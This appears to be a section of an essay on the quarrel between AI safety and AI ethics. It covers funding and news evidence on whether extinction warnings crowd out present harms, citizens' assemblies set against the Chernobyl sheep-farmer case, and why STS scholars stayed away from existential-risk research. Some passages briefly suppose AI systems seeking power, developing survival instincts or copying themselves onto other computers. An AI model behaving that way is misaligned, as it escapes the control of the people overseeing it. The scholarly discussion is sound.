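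Surveys give a rough idea of whether years of warnings have distracted people from present harms, which five headlines did not do. *What's scaring people about AI*, by Travis M., describes a US survey from October 2025 in which people rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control as the most worrying of 16 issues. People evidently still worry about present harms, though nobody knows what the ratings would have been without the warnings.

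### Grants and news coverage

There are records of research funding, but no experiments on how extinction warnings affect it. These warnings became much more prominent in spring 2023, after two widely reported open letters. Häggström cites an analysis of the following months, which found that attention and resources for AI ethics had grown substantially by the end of the year.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying when they would spend it.

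These figures make it unlikely that the warnings caused funding for AI ethics to collapse, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, so the same foundations might have given even more without the warnings. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 decisions may reflect earlier priorities. The new British taskforce and the cuts to company ethics teams that Lazar and Nelson pointed to suggest the opposite trend. But those are also only examples, and a company may cut an ethics team for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as saving money or avoiding criticism.

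News coverage is easier to count, but the available studies also do not measure whether extinction warnings displace coverage of present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares coverage in six countries and finds that the risks the press emphasises vary by country. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common kind in its sample, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction dominates the news.

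Industry news may take up more space in AI coverage than either extinction warnings or present harms. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes research from 2018 in which nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The study predates the 2023 warnings, so it cannot show what they displaced, but it suggests that a newspaper covering extinction may well drop a story about a new product to do so.

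### Must one concern take from the other?

Häggström begins his reply to the critics with this uncertainty about what extinction warnings displace. If people have a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, any attention that AI safety gains must come from AI ethics. But the warnings might persuade people that AI in general deserves more attention, and some of that added attention could go to present harms.

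A little arithmetic shows what this would take. Let *T* be the total attention that people give to AI's dangers, and *b* the share that goes to present harms. If warnings change these to *T*′ and *b*′, present harms gain when:

*b*′*T*′ > *bT*

Suppose newspapers run 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 60 of them about present harms, and warnings of extinction then reduce that share to 40%. If the total rises to 180 articles, 72 of them concern present harms, a gain of 12. If it rises only to 140, the number falls to 56. The total would have to reach 150 to keep the number at 60. With a total of either 140 or 180, a critic could truthfully say that extinction had taken a larger share of the coverage, but at 180 Häggström could truthfully reply that AI ethics was better off.

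Häggström calls it an empirical question which case is more realistic, and does not claim to know the answer. He concludes, fairly, that critics have been too sure of it. He also observes that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. AI safety researchers do sometimes rank the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called replacement by machines a more serious threat than bias, but added that bias was happening now and needed urgent attention. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also argue that present harms should be discussed. Their goodwill does not answer the critics, however, because warnings could divert money from AI ethics even if everyone who issued them wanted it to get more.

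The critics' best answer is that institutions have limited time. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study everything. A reader can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, but a committee that spends a morning on rogue superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi's results do not bear on this argument, because their participants could give every danger the top rating.

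A legislature has limited time, so attention to extinction risk must displace something, but not necessarily AI ethics. Fear of extinction might lead a committee to hold six hearings on AI instead of two, leaving less time for farming or tax. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that talk of rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire. Finding out what legislatures actually did requires checking their records.

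Richards and colleagues also describe a conflict that extra time would not remove. A government that fears a runaway system may restrict the open release of AI models, which could make it harder for outsiders to inspect them and easier for a few companies to keep a monopoly. Some rules would help with both kinds of danger, and Price thinks limited resources are a reason to deal with the two together. But when a rule against one danger makes another worse, legislators have to choose, and to do so they need some idea of how large each danger is. Bristow and colleagues suggest that disagreement about the chance of losing control of AI also underlies much of the dispute over whether resources are zero-sum.

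Researchers could test the argument about lawmakers' time more directly than existing studies have, which used headlines and rating scales. They could have legislative staff read either about extinction or a neutral text, then divide 20 hearings among AI bias, AI extinction, farming, tax and other subjects. If reading about extinction led staff to replace hearings on bias with hearings on extinction, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now, and so would Häggström if the hearings replaced were on farming and tax.

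## What public deliberation adds to the assessment of catastrophic AI risk

How a legislature divides its hearings among dangers is a political choice, and many STS scholars think the public should take part in it. Some also think outsiders can improve the experts' assessment of a danger. The classic example is Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), a study of how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, dealt with government scientists after the Chernobyl accident.

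### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto British hills. Scientists and politicians said at first that the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and other upland areas, and expected to lift the ban in about three weeks.

The reasoning behind the three weeks appears in Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Lambs excrete about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. Officials had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, and the legal limit was 1,000. After 21 days, the level should therefore have been:

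1,500 × 0.5^(21 ÷ 12) ≈ 446

This is well under the limit, but the calculation works only if the lambs stop eating caesium. The scientists expected this because research had shown that lowland clay binds caesium and keeps it out of new grass. The hills have acid, peaty soil, which does not bind it, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the lambs kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and on some farms it lasted 26 years.

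In Wynne's account, scientists rather than farmers discovered the mistake about the soil, over the next two years, as they investigated why contamination stayed high. Other scientists may already have had the missing knowledge, since some ecologists told Wynne's team afterwards that they had known all along and had warned the government, which ignored them.

The farmers knew about sheep and grazing. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium fell. The farmers knew there was far too little of it, and one said that the sheep would reduce it "to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would help. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead,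 and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Anyone who wanted to protect consumers or save the farms needed these facts, whatever their values, so the analysis was incomplete without them.

Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists insisted that it came from Chernobyl, because the ratio between two forms of caesium was about two to one in fresh fallout and ten to one in older material. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, though some of their evidence was poor, such as one farmer's observation that steam from the cooling towers drifted onto the same hills. Their best contribution was to ask the ministry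 for measurements from the high hills before 1986. The ministry sent them figures for the coast instead.

Nisbet, a radiation scientist who worked on alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, describes how farmers and local experts gradually learned to work together. They helped to rule out several impractical schemes. But a new calculation by experts ended the controls in 2012. They estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the meat, rather than the caesium in it. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level. For years before that, most of those consulted, including farmers, had preferred to keep testing every sheep. Local knowledge had therefore helped more with improving the response than with measuring the danger.

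### Who has this kind of knowledge about AI?

The farmers knew about valley grass long before Chernobyl. People can also know useful things about the setting of an AI catastrophe before one happens. Engineers who run an electricity grid know which parts they could operate by hand if they stopped trusting the software. Office workers know how often their colleagues approve an AI system's recommendation without reading it.

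Facts like these could change an estimate of the risk. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that damage done by power-seeking AI systems would grow until nearly everyone was permanently disempowered. If interviews with grid and hospital staff persuaded him that people could switch to manual control more easily than he had thought, he might lower that to 30%. His overall risk estimate would then fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. He could also learn from the interviews that nobody remembers how to use the manual controls, which would raise his estimate.

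Ordinary users have relevant experience too. In a discussion with OpenAI in 2023, a woman who used ChatGPT every day compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes. She worried that people would lose the ability to think critically, and said she saw herself "falling into that same trap". This is only one person's impression, but it is evidence about gradual dependence on AI, which a laboratory test of a model would probably miss.

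No layperson has comparable knowledge of whether a future AI system would deceive its operators, and experts have only indirect evidence. In 1986, anyone could at least have tested the peat. People can still discuss an event that has not happened. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a citizens' jury in which Brussels residents used speculative fiction and computer-generated pictures to consider an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. Such a discussion can reveal what people think would be fair, but not how likely the shortage is.

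The public could supply facts about the places where people use AI, and value judgements, such as how large a risk is acceptable and who should bear it. It could also give a decision legitimacy, meaning that people who dislike the decision have some reason to accept it. A legitimate decision can still be wrong, since a fairly chosen assembly could approve a dangerous system after a fair debate.

### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

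In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and available to attend, about 2.5% of the people contacted. The organisers then drew 40 names at random, with weights to balance age, sex, education and political views.

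The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament. They identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five, and wrote 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. The table compares the worries in the earlier questionnaire with the assembly's proposals.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned (of 734) | Related proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
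| Being unable to tell real information from AI's | 77% | A label for work made by people |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection for all ages |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | None |
| Job losses | 59% | A tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | An independent body to audit ethical compliance |

More people worried about uncontrollable AI than about losing jobs. In the questionnaire, people could name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI came almost level with ethics and transparency in second place. Yet the assembly made no proposal about it. The closest the participants came was in the preamble, where they ask for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". The new federal AI office they proposed might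 also take up the problem.

The agenda may explain the omission. According to the organisers' account, the opening talk covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The politicians discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. No session was about losing control of AI. The participants also had to write proposals for Swiss politicians and society, which favours problems that a small country can tackle alone. They may also have thought, after four days, that other things mattered more.

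### The Stanford poll and other deliberations

A month earlier, Stanford University had organised a Deliberative Poll, in which people answer questions before and after discussing a subject and questioning experts with competing views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Without a control group, organisers could mistake the effect of a news story that everyone saw for the effect of the discussion.

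The groups were large enough to show only fairly big effects. If about half of each national group supports a proposal, the 95% margin of error on the difference between participants and controls is:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 202 + 0.25 ÷ 273) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

For Colorado it is 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after the discussion would be more precise.

The poll has little bearing on catastrophic risk because it concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The organisers explicitly excluded generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Colorado has since narrowed the law, after a federal lawsuit and an executive order critical of such laws (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026).

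Other exercises had similarly practical agendas. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes an earlier Stanford forum, run with Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should deal with people. The lab reported that participants in a later forum on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and wanted safeguards before agents handled medical or financial ones. In Britain, ai@cam's *A future vision for AI* (2024) describes workshops in which 40 people discussed AI in policing, education, energy and health.

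### When organisers did ask about loss of control

Very few public engagement exercises have covered loss of control or extinction, and none of these was a deliberation among randomly chosen citizens with extinction as its main question.

The largest was a ranking exercise that the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran with OpenAI in June 2023. A thousand Americans, representative by age, sex, income and region, compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) reports that the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and the participants wrote the rest, including the five most popular. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. The "Advanced AI" category, which covered systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came sixth, ahead of the categories covering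 bias and economic harm. The top three categories all concerned how people should oversee, understand and govern AI.

This suggests that Americans did not think it silly to worry about a takeover, even in 2023. But one drastic response, that AI models "should be regulated like nuclear weapons", was the third least popular statement of all. Nobody could vote for giving up AI, because the organisers removed statements they could not act on. Their example was a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This rule was practical for a company that wants to know which tests to run, but it also removed a value judgement that the public is entitled to make.

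In late 2025, a smaller group of volunteers from Project Save the World, which is concerned with global threats, discussed AI risk at length in an inquiry. In the extract in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, they consider whether someone must act now to stop AI getting out of control, and one member answers that the problem is how people govern AI rather than how they design it. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) calls a pause in development ideal but unrealistic, and recommends global regulation and a standing assembly of citizens chosen by lot. The volunteers were self-selected, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what a cross-section of the public would decide.

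### The influence of speakers and briefing material

Most people know little about AI risk, so an assembly on the subject would depend heavily on whoever explained it. The March 2026 Harvard survey gives some idea of how much influence that person could have. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

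*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the moderator, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose by six percentage points, and 54 of them did not change their estimates. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which exaggerates the change. But among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. A random sample of the public would contain many more newcomers than experts.

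This was a book talk with one guest and no control group, and a properly run assembly would also invite a sceptic. The Swiss assembly shows that the choice of speakers matters even when there are several. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised and partly funded the event, gave the opening talk and spoke again the next day. One of the assembly's proposals was lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The participants may have wanted this anyway, since they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire. They also left with a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived, but there is no way to tell whether this came from learning about AI in general or from learning about it at EPFL.

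Organisers could test how much the speakers influence an assembly's conclusions by running several assemblies at once. They would draw the members from the same pool and change only the speakers, with Soares briefing some assemblies and a sceptic such as David Thorstad briefing others. The assemblies would probably estimate the probability of catastrophe differently. But each could also name the highest probability it would accept in return for AI's benefits, and that limit need not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If the limits were similar, they would be good evidence of what the public values. If they differed as much as the estimates, they would mostly reflect the briefing.

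### Dividing the work between experts and citizens

Even supporters of citizens' assemblies do not want them to make every kind of decision. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that they are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are badly suited to finding out what went wrong in a technical incident, because that work is urgent and specialised and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

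The sheep farmers improved a technical investigation as specialists in hill farming. Chernobyl affected roughly 9,000 British farms. If each had two farmers, that made 18,000 people in a population of about 57 million, and a random panel of 40 would have had a 1.3% chance of including one of them. Drawing lots is a good way to represent the public's values, but it would rarely find the few people who know about valley grass. Collins and Evans similarly separate expertise from political rights in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. For AI, a regulator who needs to know whether a grid can run without its software should seek out the grid's operators.

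Citizens who set a limit on acceptable risk can also make some expert disagreements irrelevant. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. If an assembly would accept no more than a one in a million chance, both figures are thousands of times too high, and the government need not decide which is right before it acts. If the assembly would accept 1%, the superforecasters' figure is within the limit and the experts' is not, so it matters a great deal which is right. This does not answer Stirling's objection that both figures may be baseless, but it does show where better estimates would be worth funding.

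Xiyue's most useful suggestion is that citizens decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. Suppose engineers suspect that an AI system is copying itself onto other companies' computers. Forty citizens could not investigate that in an afternoon, but a year earlier they could have decided whether officials may shut down data centres on suspicion alone, for how many days, and what evidence they must publish later. Such limits would address Cremer and Kemp's worry that measures against a catastrophe may themselves do serious harm.

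The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that an assembly representing all of humanity, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. How fast to go depends partly on which risks are worth taking, a question that suits an assembly, but also on what the next system will be able to do, which an assembly is not suited to predict. Even an assembly independent of governments would need them to enforce its decisions.

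Assemblies are also slow. DemocracyNext promotes them, but its *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* acknowledges this, as well as their cost and the difficulty of running them on a large scale. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lot can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with AI, but one of its main examples, the French convention on climate policy, took 150 people seven long weekends. A panel that already knew the subject could no doubt meet again faster. Slowness is a weaker objection to using assemblies to decide values, because the chance of extinction that people will accept probably changes less from month to month than AI models do.

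The argument from legitimacy depends on whether anyone in power has to listen. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, holds that nobody can make legitimate decisions about AI without the people it affects most, but it also reports doubts about whether governments will take the results of public deliberation seriously. OpenAI agreed only to consider and respond to the results of the 2023 ranking exercise. The most popular of the 136 statements was a warning against relying too much on technology that people do not understand. OpenAI agreed that better tests of this danger were needed, but when it revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, overreliance was not among the three dangers it promised to track.

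## Why few science and technology studies scholars joined existential-risk research

Few STS scholars have worked in existential-risk research, and until recently few had even studied it from outside. They could have studied AI risk up close, as Wynne studied the sheep farmers of Cumbria. They were paying attention to AI, though. Nafus (2026), in *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, counted the AI presentations at the 2025 Seattle meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), a leading association in the field. Of 1,389 presentations and other events, 329 (24%) were clearly about AI.

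### Two conference programmes

Nafus, who used to lead a research lab at Intel, judged talks mainly by their titles. She left out talks on robotics and social media unless AI was clearly the speaker's main interest, so the true share of AI talks is probably higher. She noticed themes of surveillance, Silicon Valley's ideology, automation, the use of AI in science, and the materials that AI's infrastructure consumes, but not extinction or loss of control.

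The programmes of two other large meetings show a similar pattern. 4S and its European counterpart, EASST, met jointly in Amsterdam in July 2024, and EASST held its own meeting in Kraków in September 2026. The figures below count whole sessions, as listed in the programmes (EASST-4S 2024; EASST 2026), whereas Nafus's 24% counts presentations.

| | Amsterdam, 2024 | Kraków, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions and other events | About 410 | About 180 |
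| Titles that name AI | 23 | 17 |
| Titles that name existential risks or threats | 2 | 1 |
| Titles that name alignment | 1 | 0 |
| Titles that name AI safety | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the Amsterdam sessions on existential threats had AI in its title. One was about catastrophe in everyday life and the other about education. The title of the session on alignment, "Beyond value alignment", suggests that its organisers wanted to move on from the idea.

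Panel titles don't reflect everything that was discussed. In Kraków, for example, Kotsira and Goodwin ran a panel on risk, crisis and catastrophe that included a paper on how AI's effects on whole societies might connect with existential risk, and another on expectations of AGI in American newspapers. Still, organisers choose titles to attract colleagues, and they rarely put extinction or AI safety in them.

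The one 2026 Kraków session with "existential risk" in its title came from existential-risk researchers. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, Bland, Sundaram and Avin invited STS scholars to help rethink how people assess global catastrophes. They acknowledged the criticism that their field concentrates on a few futures favoured by elites and relies on ethical assumptions that most of the world does not share.

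### Stilgoe and the other exceptions

Jack Stilgoe has engaged with the subject for longer than most of his STS colleagues. In November 2017 he was a guest on *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce existential risks. He agreed with Maynard, another scholar of technological risk, that AI research leaned much too far towards speculative, long-term dangers. He thought this was partly because superintelligence is such an interesting engineering problem. He said that scientists assessing a risk tend to frame it so that the solution is technical, and that for superintelligence the answer was normally "more AI not less AI".

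That was a good description of much alignment research in 2017, but it no longer covers the whole field. In 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

Stilgoe's tone became harsher. *Autonomous systems and their attachments* (4S, 2023), a call for conference papers that listed him as the contact, claims that technology billionaires like to discuss the existential risks of superintelligence because such questions "sidestep the real politics of AI". It proposes asking instead who will pay for AI's infrastructure and how the public might resist it. In *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, Stilgoe (2024) wrote that the new research communities around AI safety and alignment were attached to a view of the technology "already overdue for an STS demolition". He objected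 especially to the view's teleology, the belief that AI is heading for a particular destination. The word "overdue" suggests that he thought his colleagues had neglected to criticise this view.

He has since taken part in a more open-ended project. In *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues use publication data and qualitative evidence to find out which public values safety papers express and how those papers describe society's needs. The answer could surprise them, although they begin by wondering whether public money should go elsewhere.

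There are other exceptions. Sundaram works in the field at Cambridge. Shazeda Ahmed began studying the epistemic culture of AI safety after writing a dissertation on China's social credit system, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025). In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos traces how rival groups each tried to get their own account of the danger accepted. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, for instance, influenced policy discussions between 2014 and 2018 despite having little or no experience programming AI.

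Apart from Sundaram, these scholars mostly study how claims about the danger gained authority, rather than how large the danger is. They have also largely left refuting the claims to others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of criticism in the media but hardly any scholarly work that developed the case against existential risk rigorously and systematically, so the demolition Stilgoe wanted was still mostly undone.

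### Present suffering and imagined futures

One explanation is that STS scholars mostly study what people do with technology, and they cannot observe how people will use it decades from now. Lee Vinsel, an STS professor at Virginia Tech, made this preference a principle in 2024. According to the education researcher Neil Selwyn's summary in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel argues that scholars who say they care about suffering should begin with people who are suffering now, and only then ask what technology has to do with it. His model is Julia Ticona's study of insecure workers, whom she recruited in places such as phone shops and petrol stations instead of starting from an app that was in the news.

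But Vinsel was complaining that colleagues who criticized technology kept focusing on inventions that hardly anybody used. Selwyn admits to being tempted to write about emotion-detecting software and brain-monitoring headbands that few schools have bought. If critics were willing to study such inventions, a preference for existing technology cannot fully explain why they stayed away from dangerous AI.

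STS scholars are also interested in the future. More than 50 titles in the Kraków programme contain some form of the word "future", in sessions on outer space, quantum technologies, food and the human gut. STS scholars usually treat a future as something that people promise, fear and spend money on today. Michalec (2025), in *Will the bubble burst?*, notes that the "sociology of expectations", which studies the effects of such promises, has been active for more than 20 years.

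Stilgoe said on the 2017 podcast that the purpose of anticipation is to prepare people for the future rather than to predict it correctly. A scholar who holds this view has little reason to join a team estimating the probability of extinction, but could still help that team plan. This well-documented difference in method explains the lack of STS forecasters better than the lack of STS collaborators.

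### Criti-hype

Vinsel also coined the word "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about the technology it attacks. For example, a critic who warns that an advertising system can control people's minds is repeating the claim that best sells the system.

The paper's example is the campaign to ban emotion-reading software in the European Union's AI Act. Early drafts focused on mass manipulation of emotions, and campaigners later shifted the text's focus to harm the software was already causing. The paper calls the imagined harms "wishful worries" and the existing ones "actual agonies". Vinsel discussed his idea on a Vice podcast titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a title that applies the idea to extinction.

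STS scholars evidently care about avoiding criti-hype. Nafus praises the many Seattle papers that "studiously avoided" it, and the Amsterdam meeting had four sessions on hype. A scholar who said that an AI system might overpower its operators would risk sounding as if they were repeating a company's marketing. This probably discouraged some scholars from joining existential-risk research, but nobody seems to have documented a paper being rejected or a supervisor warning a student away for this reason.

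The norm against criti-hype is a useful guide to research only when the critic already has good reason to think the claims are inflated. In January 2020, someone who warned that a new virus might close schools around the world would have sounded alarmist but been right. Calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is exaggerated. Showing that requires examining what the technology can do, and the label can make this work seem unnecessary.

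Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021, 16 years after the Future of Humanity Institute was founded, so the term can explain only why few scholars joined from then on. Older suspicion of hype may have had the same effect in earlier years.

### Political sympathies

STS scholars who discuss the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics tend to favour AI ethics. In *Hail to the doomers*, Roberge describes three groups: people who warn of extinction, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; people who call the warnings preposterous, such as his colleague Yann LeCun; and critics of present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. He calls Gebru and Bender's views "sociologically accurate" and regrets that they have failed to shape the global conversation. Ahmed had been a fellow at the AI Now Institute, which is best known for work on AI's present harms, and at Upturn, which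 campaigns on technology and justice.

The field's official statements express the same politics. The organisers of the October 2026 4S meeting in Toronto chose the theme "TechnoPower" and, according to the Social Science Research Council's *4S 2026 Toronto*, wanted members to consider how to reclaim power from "'tech' billionaires and oligarchs". Some billionaires have warned about superintelligence and paid for research on it, so many members would presumably have felt uncomfortable joining that research.

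However, people can dislike technology billionaires and still believe that AI could cause human extinction. The 2026 essay *AI and Constitutive Power*, published in Naked Punch, attacks the "tunnel visions" of a technology elite and describes one vision of state-backed AI as techno-fascist. It also accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as conclusive that no set of rules written by people will keep superintelligent machines safe. The essay complains that humanities scholars are "asleep at the wheel" and attributes their absence to disinterest or inertia, without offering data. If people can hold both views, politics alone does not produce the scepticism about extinction risk, though it may contribute indirectly by influencing whose papers scholars read and whom they trust.

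### Money and jobs

Funding does not readily explain why few STS scholars joined existential-risk research, because much of it favoured work on AI. According to Nafus, many scholars depend on grants reserved for AI research, universities advertise posts for AI specialists, and students take up their advisors' topics. Vinsel similarly thinks that writing about fashionable technologies brings citations, book contracts and grants.

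Nafus regrets how much attention the field gives AI. She writes that "we need to question why or whether it warrants so much attention", and argues that many aspects of AI have been "credibly framed as a con". In her view, a con may call for resistance, but it doesn't raise enough good research questions to occupy a quarter of the field. She contrasts research on AI with Annemarie Mol's book on atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries. Mol couldn't assume that readers cared about the disease, so she had to show what it could teach them about something else.

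Her concern for neglected subjects is reasonable and would apply to any fashionable topic. But how much attention AI deserves depends partly on how powerful it will become, which she does not try to settle in her essay. If existential-risk researchers were right about AI, a quarter of the programme might be too little, although they would want different papers in it.

These pressures explain why STS scholars study AI, so they cannot by themselves explain why so few study extinction. A narrower explanation is that the money for existential risk went to other kinds of researcher, and there is some evidence for this. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that OpenAI offered grants specifically for "technical research" on controlling superhuman systems. An ethnographer would have had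 difficulty qualifying for the OpenAI grants.

Suitable grants might have drawn some STS scholars into existential-risk research. Ahmed found that computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund without sharing its beliefs, and there is no obvious reason why sociologists would all have refused. The funders' lists of rejected applications would show whether any had applied.

### Whom the centres hired

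Existential-risk centres may also have been looking for people from other fields. The founders of the Oxford and Cambridge centres included philosophers but no STS scholar, and founders often hire people whose work they know how to judge.

This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture without records of who applied. Suppose a centre filled ten posts from 200 applicants without regard to discipline. If four applicants came from STS, the chance of hiring none of them would be about 81%, so their absence would be very weak evidence of a preference for other disciplines. If 40 did, the chance would be only about 10%, and one might suspect such a preference.

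Both fields are also small. The Oxford institute had about 40 staff at its largest, and most disciplines had few or no representatives there. The lack of STS scholars may therefore need less explanation than the hostility between the two fields suggests, just as a complete lack of geologists would need no special explanation. It is more striking that so few STS scholars studied existential-risk research from their own departments, since they could have done that without being hired by anyone.

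### Explaining doubt and belief in the same way

Ahmed and colleagues attributed the belief that AI may kill everyone to the influence of donors, career advice, prizes and a close community. Bloor's symmetry principle calls for the same kind of explanation of STS scepticism, which would begin with training. STS students learn to show how experts construct facts, so they see a forecast of extinction as something to deconstruct. Their colleagues reward this work, and most people at the conferences where they present it share their distrust of large technology companies.

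The networks can also be small. Michalec lists eight members of a "hype studies" collective that grew out of the Amsterdam meeting. Two of them, Bareis and Galanos, are among the few people in science and technology studies who have examined AI's existential risk, and they belong to a group formed to study exaggeration. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, as is also true of AI safety researchers. Michalec sees part of the problem, and asks her colleagues to recognise "the hype machine inside us", including the buzzwords they use to win grants.

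Some STS accounts are less symmetrical than Bloor's principle requires. The 2023 call for papers explains the billionaires' interest in superintelligence by its convenience to them. But the questions it proposes instead, on infrastructure and public resistance, are equally convenient for STS scholars, who are the experts on them. Galanos notes that Hawking and Musk could hardly program AI, but the same is presumably true of many sociologists who dismiss the danger. Galanos is more even-handed in giving a social cause for doubt as well as for belief. The abstract points out that researchers in symbolic AI, the older tradition of writing explicit rules for machines, criticised the extinction story while remembering how earlier disappointments had cost them funding.

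Nafus also partly examines STS the way STS examines other fields. She writes that STS makes social choices about what is worth knowing, "like every other site of knowledge production", and she attributes her colleagues' interest in AI to grants and jobs. She traces some of her own outlook to Intel, where no problem seemed worth researching unless it involved machine learning. But she treats the claim that much of AI is a con as credible without asking why STS scholars might find it so. One possible reason is that years of having to work on AI could make anyone tired of it, whether or not the technology deserved the attention.

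### What interviews and records could show

Interviews could separate some of these explanations if the interviewer looked beyond the reasons people gave. Most scholars would probably say they avoided existential risk because the arguments were weak, and few would say they feared what a supervisor might think. The interviewer could ask when they first read a serious argument for the danger, which one it was, and what they were working on at the time. The answers would help distinguish scholars who rejected Carlsmith's analysis after reading it, and so judged the evidence themselves, from those who had read only newspaper reports of billionaires' warnings and probably absorbed their scepticism from colleagues.

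It would be just as important to interview people who moved from one field to the other, such as Sundaram, and existential-risk researchers who considered working with STS scholars and decided against it. If hostility deterred them, they should be able to describe failed collaborations, but they may have none to describe if the two fields never had contact.

Old application records from the Oxford and Cambridge centres would help date the cause. If STS scholars applied before 2023 and stopped afterwards, the public quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is a likely cause. If they never applied, the cause must be older, and method or training becomes a more likely explanation. Conference programmes can supply part of this history with much less effort. 4S's *Accepted Open Panels* reports that more than 250 panels were accepted for Toronto. One person could read that many abstracts in a few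 days, then do the same for every meeting since 2005.

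## The critics' predictions compared with events since 2022

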